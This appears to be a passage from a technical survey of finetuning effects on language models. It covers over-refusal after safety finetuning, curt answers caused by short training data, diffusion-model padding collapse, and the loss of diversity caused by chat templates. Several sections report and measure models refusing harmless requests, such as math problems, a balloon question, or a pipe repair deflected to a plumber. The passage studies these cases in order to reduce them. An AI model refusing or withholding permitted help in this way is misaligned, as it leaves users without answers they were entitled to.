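Here ℓ is the ordinary SFT loss for one example, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the refusals. At α = 1 the model trains only on refusals. Their share of the total weight can also depend on the number of examples in each group. With 250 harmful examples, 22,000 harmless ones and α = 0.2, the harmful examples carry 0.3% of the total weight if the training program adds up the losses as in the formula, but 20% if it averages each group first. Two developers could therefore report the same α for very different mixes.

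Xue and colleagues note that most of the language in a harmful request is harmless. Such a request may begin with "Can you help me" or mention making a video, and finetuning teaches the model to associate these words, as well as the harmful part, with refusal. The researchers call the harmless words refusal triggers. To extract them, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to keep only the harmless content, and they checked that GPT-4o would answer the result. One rewritten request was for a legal and secure way to get documents out of an office filing cabinet.

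They tested these rewritten requests on a version of Llama 3 8B that refused only 3.6% of them before safety finetuning. Afterwards it refused 71% at α = 0.2 and all of them at α = 1. They also paraphrased the requests more and more loosely, until the one about the filing cabinet had become a general question about obtaining documents safely in an office. Refusals became rarer as the wording moved away from the training requests, but at α = 0.2 the model still refused 45% of the loosest versions, far more than before finetuning.

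The proposed fix uses the rewritten requests, with helpful answers, as the harmless part of the training data. The table compares 248 such examples with about 22,000 generic ones from Alpaca. The first five rows give the percentage of harmless requests the Llama 3 model refused, and the last three give the percentage of harmful requests it did not refuse.

| Test | Before safety finetuning | 22,000 generic examples | 248 matched examples |
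|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math problems) | 0 | 95.75 | 0.99 |
| SQL-1K (database queries) | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Koala (general requests) | 5 | 57.22 | 21.11 |
| JailbreakBench, harmless part | 10 | 96 | 56 |
| OR-Bench, hard part | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful) | 85.71 | 1.36 | 7.95 |
| JailbreakBench, harmful part | 80 | 0 | 3 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful) | 84.55 | 0 | 2.12 |

The matched examples did much better than the generic ones on every harmless test, although there were almost ninety times fewer of them. Even so, the table shows that refusals on Koala were four times as common as before finetuning, which contradicts Xue and colleagues' claim that their method brings refusals below the level of the untuned model. The model also still refused more than half of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench and the hard part of OR-Bench, two sets whose requests closely resemble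 harmful ones. On the three harmful tests, the model trained on the matched data let through an average of 4.4% of requests, compared with 0.5% for the one trained on the generic data.

The model refused nearly all math problems even though it had seen 22,000 ordinary requests with normal answers. For the database queries, Xue and colleagues point to words such as "drop" and "execute", which can sound dangerous in other contexts, but this explanation hardly applies to school math. A more likely reason is that Alpaca's requests differ from the harmful ones in many ways besides harm, including style and subject, so a model can fit the data by answering requests that resemble Alpaca's and refusing the rest. When harmless and harmful requests share wording and subjects, the model has to tell them apart by harm.

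The GSM8K figure is also an extreme case. Qwen2.5 refused 30% of the math problems with the generic data, and the same Llama model refused none when trained using reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward instead of SFT. The method detects refusals by stock phrases, so it would miss a reply that withholds the answer in other words.

The main comparison changes both the number of harmless examples and their wording. A smaller experiment changes only the wording, replacing the matched examples with looser paraphrases. Refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55% with fairly loose paraphrases and to 60% with the loosest, about the same as with the 22,000 generic examples. The matched set's advantage on this test therefore depended on its wording resembling that of the harmful requests. Looser wording also made the model safer, cutting compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench from 8% to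 about 4%.

### How refusals spread early in training

A learning-dynamics analysis follows what one training step does to the answers for other prompts. When a step makes a model more likely to refuse prompt x, it changes weights that the model also uses for prompt x′. According to Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, the effect on the first token is roughly

change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

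K measures how similar the two prompts' gradients are. A gradient describes how the model's output for a prompt responds to small changes in each weight. If the gradients are similar, a training step that changes one answer tends to change the other in the same direction.

To test this, Lu and colleagues repeated the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs recipe on three newer models, with 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals. They calculated K for small samples of prompts from XSTest and Alpaca. K between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes stayed high throughout finetuning. Ordinary SFT therefore does little to separate them, and each refusal it teaches carries over to the look-alikes.

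Early in training, the effect extends even to plainly harmless requests. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms rose to about 10%, although fewer than 5% of the training examples were refusals. This figure is the combined probability of a list of typical refusals, not the share of actual responses that were refusals. The model seems to learn the stock refusal before it learns when to use it. Most users would never see this in a finished model, but stopping training too early could leave the model with a raised probability of refusing ordinary requests.

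The same reasoning helps to explain why matched examples are effective. Suppose K is 0.8 between a look-alike and a harmful prompt, but only 0.1 between the look-alike and a generic harmless prompt. If the steps are otherwise equal, cancelling the push toward refusal from one harmful example takes eight generic examples, or one matched example whose K with the look-alike is 0.8. These numbers are invented, and real steps become smaller as the model gets an example right, but they illustrate why adding more generic data can be inefficient.

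Lu and colleagues add a training stage before the safety finetuning. It uses 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones, and adjusts the model's earlier layers so that their representations of the two groups move apart. OR-Bench prompts were not used in this stage. On that benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 34% without the added stage, and Llama 3 8B answered 85%, compared with 59%. The share of safe replies to harmful prompts fell by only one or two points, to 94% for Qwen and 91% for Llama.

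The extra stage also lowered Llama's accuracy from 45% to 39% on the science questions of OpenBookQA and from 56% to 51% on the harder part of ARC, another science test. A judge model rated Llama's answers after this stage above those from the ordinary recipe in 46% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality.

The researchers also tried simply adding the harmless XSTest prompts to the SFT data. This raised compliance on OR-Bench from 34% to 53% for Qwen2.5-7B, but made no difference for Llama and slightly lowered the score of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Xue and colleagues had succeeded with 248 examples, but those were worded like the particular requests that the models were learning to refuse, and they made up the whole harmless part of the data. The 250 XSTest prompts were not matched to the refused requests in this way and made up only about 1% of the training set. Harmless look-alikes may need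 both to match the wording of the refused requests closely and to make up a large enough share of the data.

### Stock refusals and explanations

Refusals can also vary in structure. In the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs data, most begin with a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request", and then explain what is wrong. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, used a language model to rewrite the replies from 256 of these examples in several forms. They then finetuned base models on each version together with the same 1,024 general examples, so that only the structure of the refusals differed.

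The table shows the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with. OKTest is another set of harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words, while AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests. The figures should therefore be high in the second and third columns and low in the last two.

| Form of the refusals in training | XSTest, harmless | OKTest, harmless | AdvBench, harmful | MaliciousInstruct, harmful |
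|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Stock refusal alone | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Explanation, then stock refusal | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Explanation alone | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Explanation in general terms | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Models complied with 39% of the harmless XSTest prompts when the stock sentence came at the beginning of the training refusals, 60% when it came at the end, and 71% when it was removed. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained with stock refusals apologized and said it couldn't help with anything potentially harmful, while the model trained on explanations alone gave instructions. Explanations that named the requested action worked better than those that used phrases such as "this kind of behavior",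 probably because they connect the refusal to what makes the request harmful.

With request-specific explanations, Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose only slightly, from 2% to 4% on AdvBench and from 2% to 5% on MaliciousInstruct. Mistral-7B's rose more, from 1% to 6% on AdvBench and from 0% to 8% on MaliciousInstruct, while its compliance with harmless XSTest prompts rose from 49% to 83%. On four further tests that include adversarially worded requests, Llama's compliance with harmful requests averaged 20% with explanations alone and 21% with stock refusals placed before them.

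When refusals share a stock opening, the first token can determine whether the model refuses. After the opening words of an apology, a refusal is the most natural continuation, whatever the request was. On the harmless XSTest prompts, the first-token entropy of the model trained with stock refusals was equivalent to about 1.3 equally likely tokens, compared with 2.3 for the model trained on explanations alone. The difference was much smaller on ordinary requests.

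Kim and Kim also tested whether the meaning of the opening matters. They put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation in the safety examples, and Llama's compliance on XSTest dropped from 71% to 44%. That is almost as low as with the apology, though the phrase contains no refusal. The phrase became a marker for safety replies because it opened them. Using fifteen different refusal statements instead of the usual ones raised compliance from 39% to 55%, still well below the result with no statement. The same change made no difference for Gemma-2-9B on XSTest.

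In another experiment, the stock refusal appeared only in training replies to requests containing a particular word. When that word was "shoot", about 51 training replies were enough to reduce compliance with harmless requests containing it from 88% to 72%, while compliance with requests about drugs or killing barely changed. The effect was less specific for "money", where compliance fell from 60% to 36% when the refusals were attached to that word, but also fell to 42% when they were attached to a different one.

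The advantage of explanations over stock refusals isn't due to length. Cutting the explanations to their first sentence made them about as long as the stock refusals, and compliance on XSTest was still 74%. Explanations also worked better without finetuning. When Kim and Kim put a few example conversations in the prompt of the Llama base model, it answered 81% of the harmless XSTest prompts if the refusals in the examples were explanations, and 52% if those refusals began with a stock statement.

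The scoring may exaggerate the gap. The judge model counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any disclaimer, even when useful help followed, and a model that has learned a stock apology will produce more such replies. However, the strict rule also catches replies that sound helpful but hold back the answer. For example, after training with the "Thank you for asking!" opening, Llama was asked how to fix a cracked pipe and recommended a plumber. A search for refusal phrases would count that as an answer. Human raters agreed with the strict judge much more closely than with a lenient one.

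Explanations alone also have a drawback for users, because the model may call something illegal or dangerous without plainly saying that it won't help. Adding that statement at the end would be clearer, but in this experiment it lowered compliance on XSTest by 11 points.

### Amount, matching or wording

Of these studies, only Kim and Kim's varied the amount and the wording of the refusals together. It increased the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048 and kept the rest of the setup the same. The table gives Llama's compliance with the harmless XSTest prompts.

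| Safety examples | Share of training set | Stock refusal alone | Stock refusal, then explanation | Explanation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20% | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| 512 | 33% | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 1,024 | 50% | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 2,048 | 67% | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The effect of adding safety examples depends on how the refusals are worded. With bare stock refusals, eight times as many examples cut compliance with harmless requests from 48% to 16%. With explanations alone, compliance hardly changed, even though safety examples made up two thirds of the training set, a larger share than in OpenAI's warning. The other three models were less stable, and Qwen2.5-7B's compliance fell from 65% to 54% with explanations alone. Still, explanations alone gave the fewest false refusals for all four models at every dataset size.

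In this evidence, wording and matching therefore both matter more than the number of examples. Close matching cut refusals on Koala from 60% to 21% without increasing that number. The effects of wording and matching look similar in size, but they are hard to rank because no experiment here varies both and the studies count refusals differently. Changing the wording is easier because it requires no new prompts, and it reduced Llama's safety less than matching reduced that of the Llama 3 model in Xue and colleagues' tests.

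A developer whose model refuses too many harmless requests could therefore first rewrite the stock refusals as specific explanations, then add harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones, and only then adjust the proportions. The proportions still matter, because Xue and colleagues' model refused all the rewritten harmless requests when its training data contained only refusals.

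## Answers that are too short: brief reference answers and padding

A finetuning set full of short answers can make a model curt, just as one full of refusals can make it refuse too often. In one example from 2023, a user showed a model called InstructBLIP a photo of a man ironing clothes on the back of a moving car, asked whether this was unusual and requested a detailed explanation. The model replied only "yes". Diffusion language models, which fill in a text of fixed length instead of writing from left to right, can give equally short answers because of how developers pad their training examples.

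### One-word answers in InstructBLIP's data

*InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model of the same name that answers questions about images. A small component, the Q-Former, passes visual information from the model's image encoder to its language model. The training data combined thirteen public datasets. Several came from visual question answering research, where the reference answer is often a single word such as "yellow". Another contained conversations and detailed descriptions.

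Dai and colleagues wrote 10 to 15 prompt templates for each task. They foresaw the risk, so for datasets with short answers they put words such as "short" or "briefly" into some of the templates. Others, including one with only the image and the question, contained no hint about length.

The resulting habit depended on how a question was phrased. In the InstructBLIP paper, the model wrote a full paragraph about what appears to be the same photo when asked what was unusual about it. "Is this unusual?" looks more like a yes-or-no question from the short-answer datasets. However, these are single examples.

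Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, blamed two design choices for the short answers. Prompts that just labeled the question "Q" and the answer "A" didn't specify which format to use. Dai and colleagues had also kept the language model frozen and trained only the Q-Former, so the Q-Former had to control answer length through its visual output and may have been too small to do that.

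### Telling the model when to be brief

For their own model, LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues added one sentence to the training questions with short answers: "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." They added similar instructions to multiple-choice questions and captions, but not to conversations. They also trained the language model itself.

About 70% of LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 training items came from datasets with brief answers, such as words, option letters, captions or coordinates. If the questions gave no clue about length, a model that reproduced these proportions would answer briefly about 70% of the time, whatever the user wanted. But if every short example includes an instruction to answer briefly and no long example does, the model can learn to be brief only when that instruction is present.

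Labeling only some of the short examples works much less well. If half of them include the instruction, the prompts without it are paired with 35 short answers for every 30 long ones, so the model will answer those prompts briefly 54% of the time. If 90% include it, the model will still answer them briefly 19% of the time. This may be why the occasional "briefly" in InstructBLIP's templates was not enough.

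The table shows the effect of adding a short-answer dataset, VQAv2, to the original LLaVA, and then adding the instruction. MME consists of yes-or-no questions about images. In MM-Vet, GPT-4 grades open-ended answers.

| Model | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, 14 billion parameters | 1212.8 | 25.6 |
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| LLaVA with VQAv2 | 1197.0 | 27.7 |
| LLaVA with VQAv2 and the instruction | 1323.8 | 26.3 |

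The instruction raised the MME score by 127 points but lowered the conversation score by 1.4, so the experiment doesn't show that the instruction improves conversation. Adding short answers without the instruction had not hurt the conversation score, so the frozen language model may have been a large part of InstructBLIP's problem. The table doesn't report answer length, so the direct evidence for length control comes from examples in which the finished LLaVA-1.5 described the ironing photo in a word, a sentence or a paragraph, as requested.

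LLaVA-1.5 also followed format instructions that were not in its training data. When told to reply "Unanswerable" if an image lacked the necessary information, it did so for 67.8% of unanswerable questions, compared with 11.1% without the instruction. The language model could probably follow such instructions already. Even before LLaVA's training on visual instructions, the single-word instruction changed its answer about a shirt from a full sentence to "Yellow."

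Developers still use this method. *EndoChat* (2025), which describes an assistant for endoscopic surgery, uses a nearly identical sentence for short answers and has GPT-4V expand some of them into full sentences. *ControlMed* (2025) applies it to a medical model's written reasoning by adding the markers "/short", "/medium" and "/long" to the training examples.

### Short factual answers in 2026

Short reference answers also affect text-only models that can already write at length. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) finetuned three chat models of about 4 billion parameters on new facts from engineering documents and biomedical articles. Each run made one pass over 9,600 questions. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' own answers to general instructions averaged about 340.

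After finetuning, the median reply on IFEval fell from 190 words to 20, and solutions to MATH problems fell from 242 words to 42. When asked for a letter to a friend in lowercase, one model wrote 155 words before finetuning and a single sentence afterward: "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." Accuracy fell by an average of 35 points on four tests that require written answers, but by only 0.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that the researchers scored from the probabilities of the options. The models still had most of their knowledge, and a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the drop in accuracy on written answers.

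Short answers were only part of the problem. On IFEval, the models' success rate fell by 11 points on length requirements and by at least 55 points on requirements for structure or specific content. On a set of reasoning problems, the scoring program could not extract an answer from 45% of replies, up from 6%.

To prevent this, Shi and colleagues had each original model answer 9,600 general instructions before finetuning. Each training step combined 32 factual examples with 32 of these saved answers. A KL penalty on the saved answers kept the model's token probabilities close to the original model's. The table compares this method with variants that use other text. Score losses are averages over five tests, including MMLU.

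| Text used to preserve the original behavior | IFEval reply length, compared with original | Average score loss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 28.1 |
| The short factual answers | 19% | 20.6 |
| Text the model generated without a prompt or chat template | 62% | 9.2 |
| A dataset's answers to general instructions | 74% | 7.5 |
| The model's own answers to those instructions | 85% | 2.4 |

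The models still learned about as many new facts as with ordinary finetuning. The fourth row used the standard SFT loss instead of the KL penalty, but this explains little of the difference, since training on the model's own answers with the standard loss lowered the score by only 3.1 points. Matching the original length also wasn't enough to preserve accuracy. Training on the dataset's answers kept MATH solutions at their original length but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, compared with 0.2 for the method in the last row.

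The method doubles the number of examples per step, and Shi and colleagues tested it only on small models and short training runs. They didn't try adding a format instruction to the factual questions, which would take less compute. The instruction might preserve long answers to other prompts, but a training set that contains only short answers has no examples of how to respond when the instruction is absent.

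The length of the longest training answers also affects how long a model's outputs can get. *LongWriter* (2024) removed answers above 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words from the SFT data of a 9-billion-parameter model, and the model's longest outputs were then about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), most models struggled more to meet length requirements as the requested length grew, but a LongWriter model continued to meet them.

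### How padding makes diffusion models stop early

A diffusion language model starts with a window of masked positions and fills them in over many steps, in any order. Each step can use everything already in the window, including text to the right. During training, developers mask random tokens in complete examples, and the model learns to restore them.

Training examples vary in length, so developers pad the shorter ones, usually with end tokens. This padding is harmless in a left-to-right model, because the loss excludes it and earlier positions can't attend to it. A diffusion model, however, must restore the padding along with the rest of the text.

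When a 100-token answer is padded to fill a 1,024-token window, the other 924 positions contain end tokens, and only the first marks the end of the answer. If every position is equally likely to be masked, 90% of the tokens the model learns to predict are end tokens.

The effect depends on position. Let F(m) be the share of training answers with at most m tokens. Position i contains an end token whenever the answer has at most i − 1 tokens, so a model that fits the data gives the end token a probability of F(i − 1) there. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *VoidPadding*, trained a model with this padding, and its end-token probabilities in an empty window closely followed the distribution of answer lengths.

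This would be a useful signal of length if the model filled the window from left to right. But diffusion models usually fill the positions they are most confident about first, and those are at the far end. Once every position from r onward contains an end token, the probability of an end token at an earlier position i rises to

F(i − 1) / F(r − 1)

Suppose the training answers are spread evenly between 1 and 400 tokens, and the model ignores the question. In an empty window, the end token is more likely than not from position 202 onward. Once the model fills those positions with end tokens, the answer can be at most 201 tokens long, and the end token becomes more likely than not from position 102 onward. Filling those positions cuts the limit to 101 tokens. The next round cuts it to 51, and so on until almost no room is left for the answer. A real model also takes the question into account,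 which can stop the collapse.

One experiment in *VoidPadding*, shown for only one problem, supports this account. When the researchers prevented a model from attending to end tokens it had already placed, the model still placed them at the far end of the window, but it then wrote the correct answer.

*Rainbow Padding* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) documents how the collapse makes answers shorter when the window is larger. Given 128 tokens, the diffusion model LLaDA wrote a working Python function for factorials, but given 1,024 it wrote "Sure," and filled the rest with end tokens.

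### Training on the first 16 end tokens

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *BackPlay* when they finetuned LLaDA on examples padded to 1,024 tokens. Of the end tokens after each answer, they allowed only the first 16 to be masked. The rest always stay visible, so the model never has to predict them. For a 100-token answer, end tokens now make up 16 of the 116 positions that can be masked, or 14% instead of 90%.

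*BackPlay* reports that this solved the problem but doesn't compare results with and without the change. Its models also generated text in blocks of 32 tokens, finishing each block before starting the next, which by itself prevents end tokens from spreading backward from the far end. The finetuned model solved 75% of GSM8K problems, but Kim and colleagues got 77% from a LLaDA model with ordinary end-token padding when they divided the window into 16 blocks. The comparison is rough because the training data differed, but the blocks could explain *BackPlay*'s good score.

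Generating in blocks removes much of the freedom to fill in text in any order, and the results depend on the block size. With four blocks instead of 16, the end-padded model's GSM8K score fell to 42%.

### Rainbow Padding and VoidPadding

Rainbow Padding ends the answer with one end token and fills the remaining positions with a repeating cycle of seven different padding tokens. Since no single token dominates the far end of the window, the model is less confident there and tends to write the answer first. Kim and colleagues finetuned two copies of LLaDA's base model on the same 500,000 examples, changing only the padding. These results are for a 1,024-token window and no blocks.

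| Test | End-token padding: accuracy | Answer length in tokens | Rainbow Padding: accuracy | Answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.9% | 1.4 | 34.3% | 286 |
| GSM8K | 40.2% | 10.6 | 79.6% | 116 |
| HumanEval | 20.7% | 13.7 | 40.2% | 129 |

Rainbow Padding also works on models already finetuned with end-token padding. One pass over the same 500,000 examples raised the finetuned LLaDA model's GSM8K score from 3% to 73%. The results for Dream, another diffusion model, are less clear. The finetuned Dream model's accuracy on MATH rose from 0% to 32%, but its answers averaged 984 tokens in a 1,024-token window. When the researchers instead finetuned Dream's base model with Rainbow Padding, its MATH answers averaged 942 tokens in the same window and 470 in a 512-token window. Dream seems to have nearly filled each window, so it may not have learned when to stop on these problems.

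In this study, a single separate padding token gave only 16% on GSM8K, because the model became too confident about that token instead. *VoidPadding* also uses one padding token but avoids the problem by forbidding the model to output it. Generation stops once the model has filled every position before the first end token. With a 512-token window and no blocks, LLaDA solved 79% of GSM8K problems with VoidPadding, 67% with Rainbow Padding and 28% in its original form. But on HumanEval the original did best, with 45% compared with 41% for VoidPadding and 36% for Rainbow Padding.

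*Diffusion LLM with Native Variable Generation Lengths* (2025) always masks the end token during training so that the model must learn to predict it. It also packs several unrelated examples into one sequence.

### Telling the causes apart

The easiest test is to compare the lengths of the training answers, the finetuned model's answers and the original model's answers. If the finetuned model's answers have moved toward the training answers in length, as in *InstructReplay*, the data mix is the likely cause. If they are far shorter than the training answers for similar prompts, something is wrong with how the model stops. LLaDA's 1.4-token answers to MATH problems can't be due to short training answers, since training on the same data with different padding produced 286-token answers.

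Finetuning can also narrow the spread of answer lengths. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), putting examples of short answers in the prompt reduced a small Llama model's average answer to trivia questions from 7.1 to 5.9 tokens, but the standard deviation stayed above 4. Finetuning reduced the average to 4.7 and the standard deviation to 1.6. However, training on short answers doesn't always shorten a model's replies. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) finetuned Phi-3-mini on human-written answers to make its replies shorter, but they became about 25% longer. The paper suggests one possible cause is a fault in the model's stopping mechanism, which can also produce models that never stop.

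A second test is to ask explicitly for a long answer. If the model writes one, it can still produce long answers and only defaults to short ones, so a format instruction in the training data may be enough to fix the problem. The original model should get the same request for comparison, because even good models write less than the limit allows. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), average response length under a 1,000-word limit ranged from 280 words for Grok 4 to 881 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

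If the model still answers briefly when asked for detail, that alone doesn't identify the cause, since InstructBLIP also ignored such a request. For a diffusion model, the next step is to repeat the prompt with a smaller window. If the answers get longer, that points to padding. Another option is to forbid the end token temporarily. In *VoidPadding*, this raised LLaDA's GSM8K score from 28% to 71%, counting only the first answer it gave, so the model could already write full solutions. Forbidding the token isn't a good permanent fix, because the model often continues after finishing and repeats its answer.

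The most direct test is to check the probability of the end token at each position. For a diffusion model, this takes one pass over a prompt followed by an empty window. In LLaDA, the probability approached 1 toward the end of the window before the model had written anything. With Rainbow Padding, no padding token had a probability above 0.2 at that point.

To check whether a left-to-right model has a habit of short answers, a developer can feed it a long reference answer and record the probability of the end token after each word. A high probability right after the first phrase suggests the habit. If the probability is high there only when the prompt asks for a word or phrase, the model has correctly learned to follow the format instruction.

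## Random news headlines: how the chat template narrows answers

The chat template can narrow a model's answers even when the request and the weights stay the same. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) asked a finetuned model for random news and collected 1,024 headlines with the request as plain text and 1,024 with it inside the chat template. The plain prompt produced headlines about sports, health, politics and other subjects. With the template, the headlines were overwhelmingly about science.

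### Five models and nine tasks

The full comparison used small finetuned versions of Llama 3, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Phi-3.5, all at temperature 1. For six tasks, each model wrote ten answers to each of 512 prompts, and the score is the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. For the other three tasks, GPT-4o labeled each answer with its topic, destination or book title, and the score is the entropy of the labels. The table shows averages over the five models.

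| Task | Chat template | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CommonGen (sentences from given words) | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| ELI5 (explanations) | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Natural Questions | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| ROCStories (stories) | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Story Cloze (stories) | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| News topics (entropy) | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Travel destinations (entropy) | 2.07 | 3.14 |
| Book titles (entropy) | 3.03 | 4.09 |

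The plain prompt gave more variety in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The exceptions were Llama on CommonGen, Tülu on travel, and Qwen on news and books. The largest change was in Llama's book recommendations, where entropy rose from 1.49 to 4.03. If the paper uses natural logarithms, that is equivalent to going from about 4 equally likely titles to about 56.

Yun and colleagues define their entropy scores as normalized, which would cap them at 1, but the travel and book scores are well above that. The news scores also seem to be on a different scale from those in a later test of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where news entropy was 0.32 with the template and 1.68 without it, equivalent to about 1.4 and 5.4 equally likely topics.

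Raising the temperature increased variety with both prompts, but much less with the template. The template also lowered next-token entropy over the first 50 tokens of an answer. The same pattern appeared in both larger and smaller Qwen3 models.

### Which part of the template matters

To find out which part of the template causes the narrowing, the researchers compared four versions of the prompt on three models and three tasks:

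- *Full template:* the model's own special markers and role names.
- *Fake template:* the same layout, with invented markers in place of the real ones.
- *Minimal dialogue:* no special markers, only "user:" before the request and "assistant:" after it.
- *Plain prompt:* the request alone.

The plain prompt gave the most variety. Replacing the template's markers with invented ones increased variety only a little, and the minimal dialogue still produced much less variety than the plain prompt. The exact markers therefore don't seem necessary to narrow the answers, since text that merely looks like a conversation can do so too.

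The experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of the template's parts. Llama's fake template keeps the word "user", and Qwen's keeps a system message describing the model as a helpful assistant, which the minimal dialogue removes. No version tests the final "assistant:" cue alone. Without that cue, a model may add more instructions to the request or write something else, and a diversity score counts this as variety.

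The role names may also have narrowed answers before finetuning. Fortier and colleagues found that base models' metaphors converged when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help." Yun and colleagues tested only finetuned models. Running the four versions on base models would show how much of the narrowing comes from associations learned in pretraining.

### A learned trigger or a change in the whole model

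Yun and colleagues propose that the template becomes a trigger during finetuning. Every training example places the same markers around the request, and the loss raises the probability of the example answer given both the request and the markers. The markers can therefore come to trigger the narrow range of answers learned with them. Finetuning includes no requests without markers, so it changes the answers to such requests only through the weights that both kinds of input share.

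*Mid-Think* (2026) gives evidence that training formats can create triggers like this. Qwen3-8B was trained on reasoning that began with "Okay", and starting its reply with that word can trigger reasoning. Starting with "We" has almost no effect on Qwen3-8B but triggers reasoning in a model whose training examples used "We". Chat markers seem to be less specific triggers, since the invented ones still reduced variety.

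If finetuning had narrowed the whole model, however, the answers would be less varied even without a template. Telling the two explanations apart takes three measurements: the base model's diversity (D_base), the finetuned model's diversity with a plain prompt (D_plain), and its diversity with the template (D_chat). The total loss is then

D_base − D_chat = (D_base − D_plain) + (D_plain − D_chat)

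The first difference is the diversity lost even without the template, which would be zero if the template were the only cause. The second is the template's additional effect, which would be zero if the model had narrowed equally for every prompt. Yun and colleagues measured only the second in their main comparison.

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured all three for stories by five pairs of base and finetuned models. Finetuning reduced variety even with a plain prompt, and the template reduced it further. The template's effect was statistically significant for every model and measure except one measure of wording for Llama 3.1. The researchers began each story with the first 20 tokens of one written by a person, to make sure that the models wrote stories. This makes it less likely that the plain prompt's outputs seemed more varied only because fewer of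 them were stories. However, the two prompts differed slightly in wording, because the plain one introduced a story while the other asked for one.

Changes in the weights also narrow models' choices of random numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared these choices before and after instruction tuning, using the same prompt, and found that they became less even in all 15 usable pairs of models.

Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, made the same three-way comparison for disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". Eight pairs of base and finetuned models answered questions that invited them to describe themselves. Disclaimers appeared in 12% of the base models' answers, 36% of the finetuned models' answers without a template and 53% with one. Finetuned models showed 24 points of the 41-point increase without the template, and adding it contributed the other 17. These percentages don't measure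 diversity, but they show that finetuned weights and a template can both contribute to a stock phrase. Removing the template doesn't make a finetuned model answer like its base model, either. Claims to have feelings appeared in 15% of the finetuned models' answers without a template, compared with 5.5% for the base models and 1% with the template.

The idea that the chat template triggers narrow answers is compatible with the Olmo 3 result that suppressing written reasoning restores little variety on most tasks. Karouzos and colleagues suppressed reasoning with an empty reasoning section, which leaves the chat markers in place, including the cue to answer as an assistant. A plain prompt removes these markers. They conclude that changes at inference time can't fix the loss of variety, but their experiment tested only the removal of reasoning. A narrow response to the template is also stored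 in the weights, even though it may appear only when the template is present.

### What happens to quality

To test whether a plain prompt makes a model follow instructions less well, Yun and colleagues finetuned the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on Tülu 3's SFT data in several formats. The table shows two diversity scores and the percentage of correct answers on three tests. The base model scored 26% on GSM8K, 18% on IFEval and 26% on HumanEval.

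| Training format | Format in use | Story variety (ROCStories) | News entropy | GSM8K | IFEval | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.36 | 1.57 | 39% | 31% | 16% |
| Template | Plain | 0.47 | 2.36 | 24% | 16% | 30% |
| Plain | Plain | 0.40 | 2.23 | 44% | 31% | 13% |
| Template, with one third unformatted text | Template | 0.38 | 1.99 | 40% | 32% | 11% |

Dropping the template after training meant that the model was used in a different format from the one it was trained on. Its math and instruction-following scores fell below the base model's, but its HumanEval score nearly doubled and its MMLU score hardly changed.

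The added variety didn't make up for the loss of quality on open-ended requests. On 805 questions from AlpacaEval, the model wrote up to 32 answers per question and a reward model picked the best. The template gave better results at every number of samples, even though more varied answers should benefit more from picking the best.

### Plain training, varied templates and other remedies

Training on plain prompts from the start worked better. Compared with the template, it produced more varied answers on eight of the nine tasks, similar or better scores for math and instruction following, and better results on AlpacaEval. But its HumanEval score was lower, and the variety of its ROCStories answers rose by only about a third as much as when the researchers dropped the template after training. A plain format also has no clear way to separate speakers or mark standing instructions, which most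 chat products need.

This result complicates the trigger explanation. If narrow answers were simply tied to the format used in training, a model trained on plain prompts should give narrow answers to plain prompts. Its stories partly fit that prediction, but its answers to Natural Questions were even more varied (0.72) than the template-trained model's answers to plain prompts (0.67). One possible reason is that plain prompts share no fixed marker, so the model has less to associate with a general habit of answering narrowly.

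Dropping the template is riskier when further training a model that has already been finetuned. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that this strongly degraded instruction following, so the researchers put the template back.

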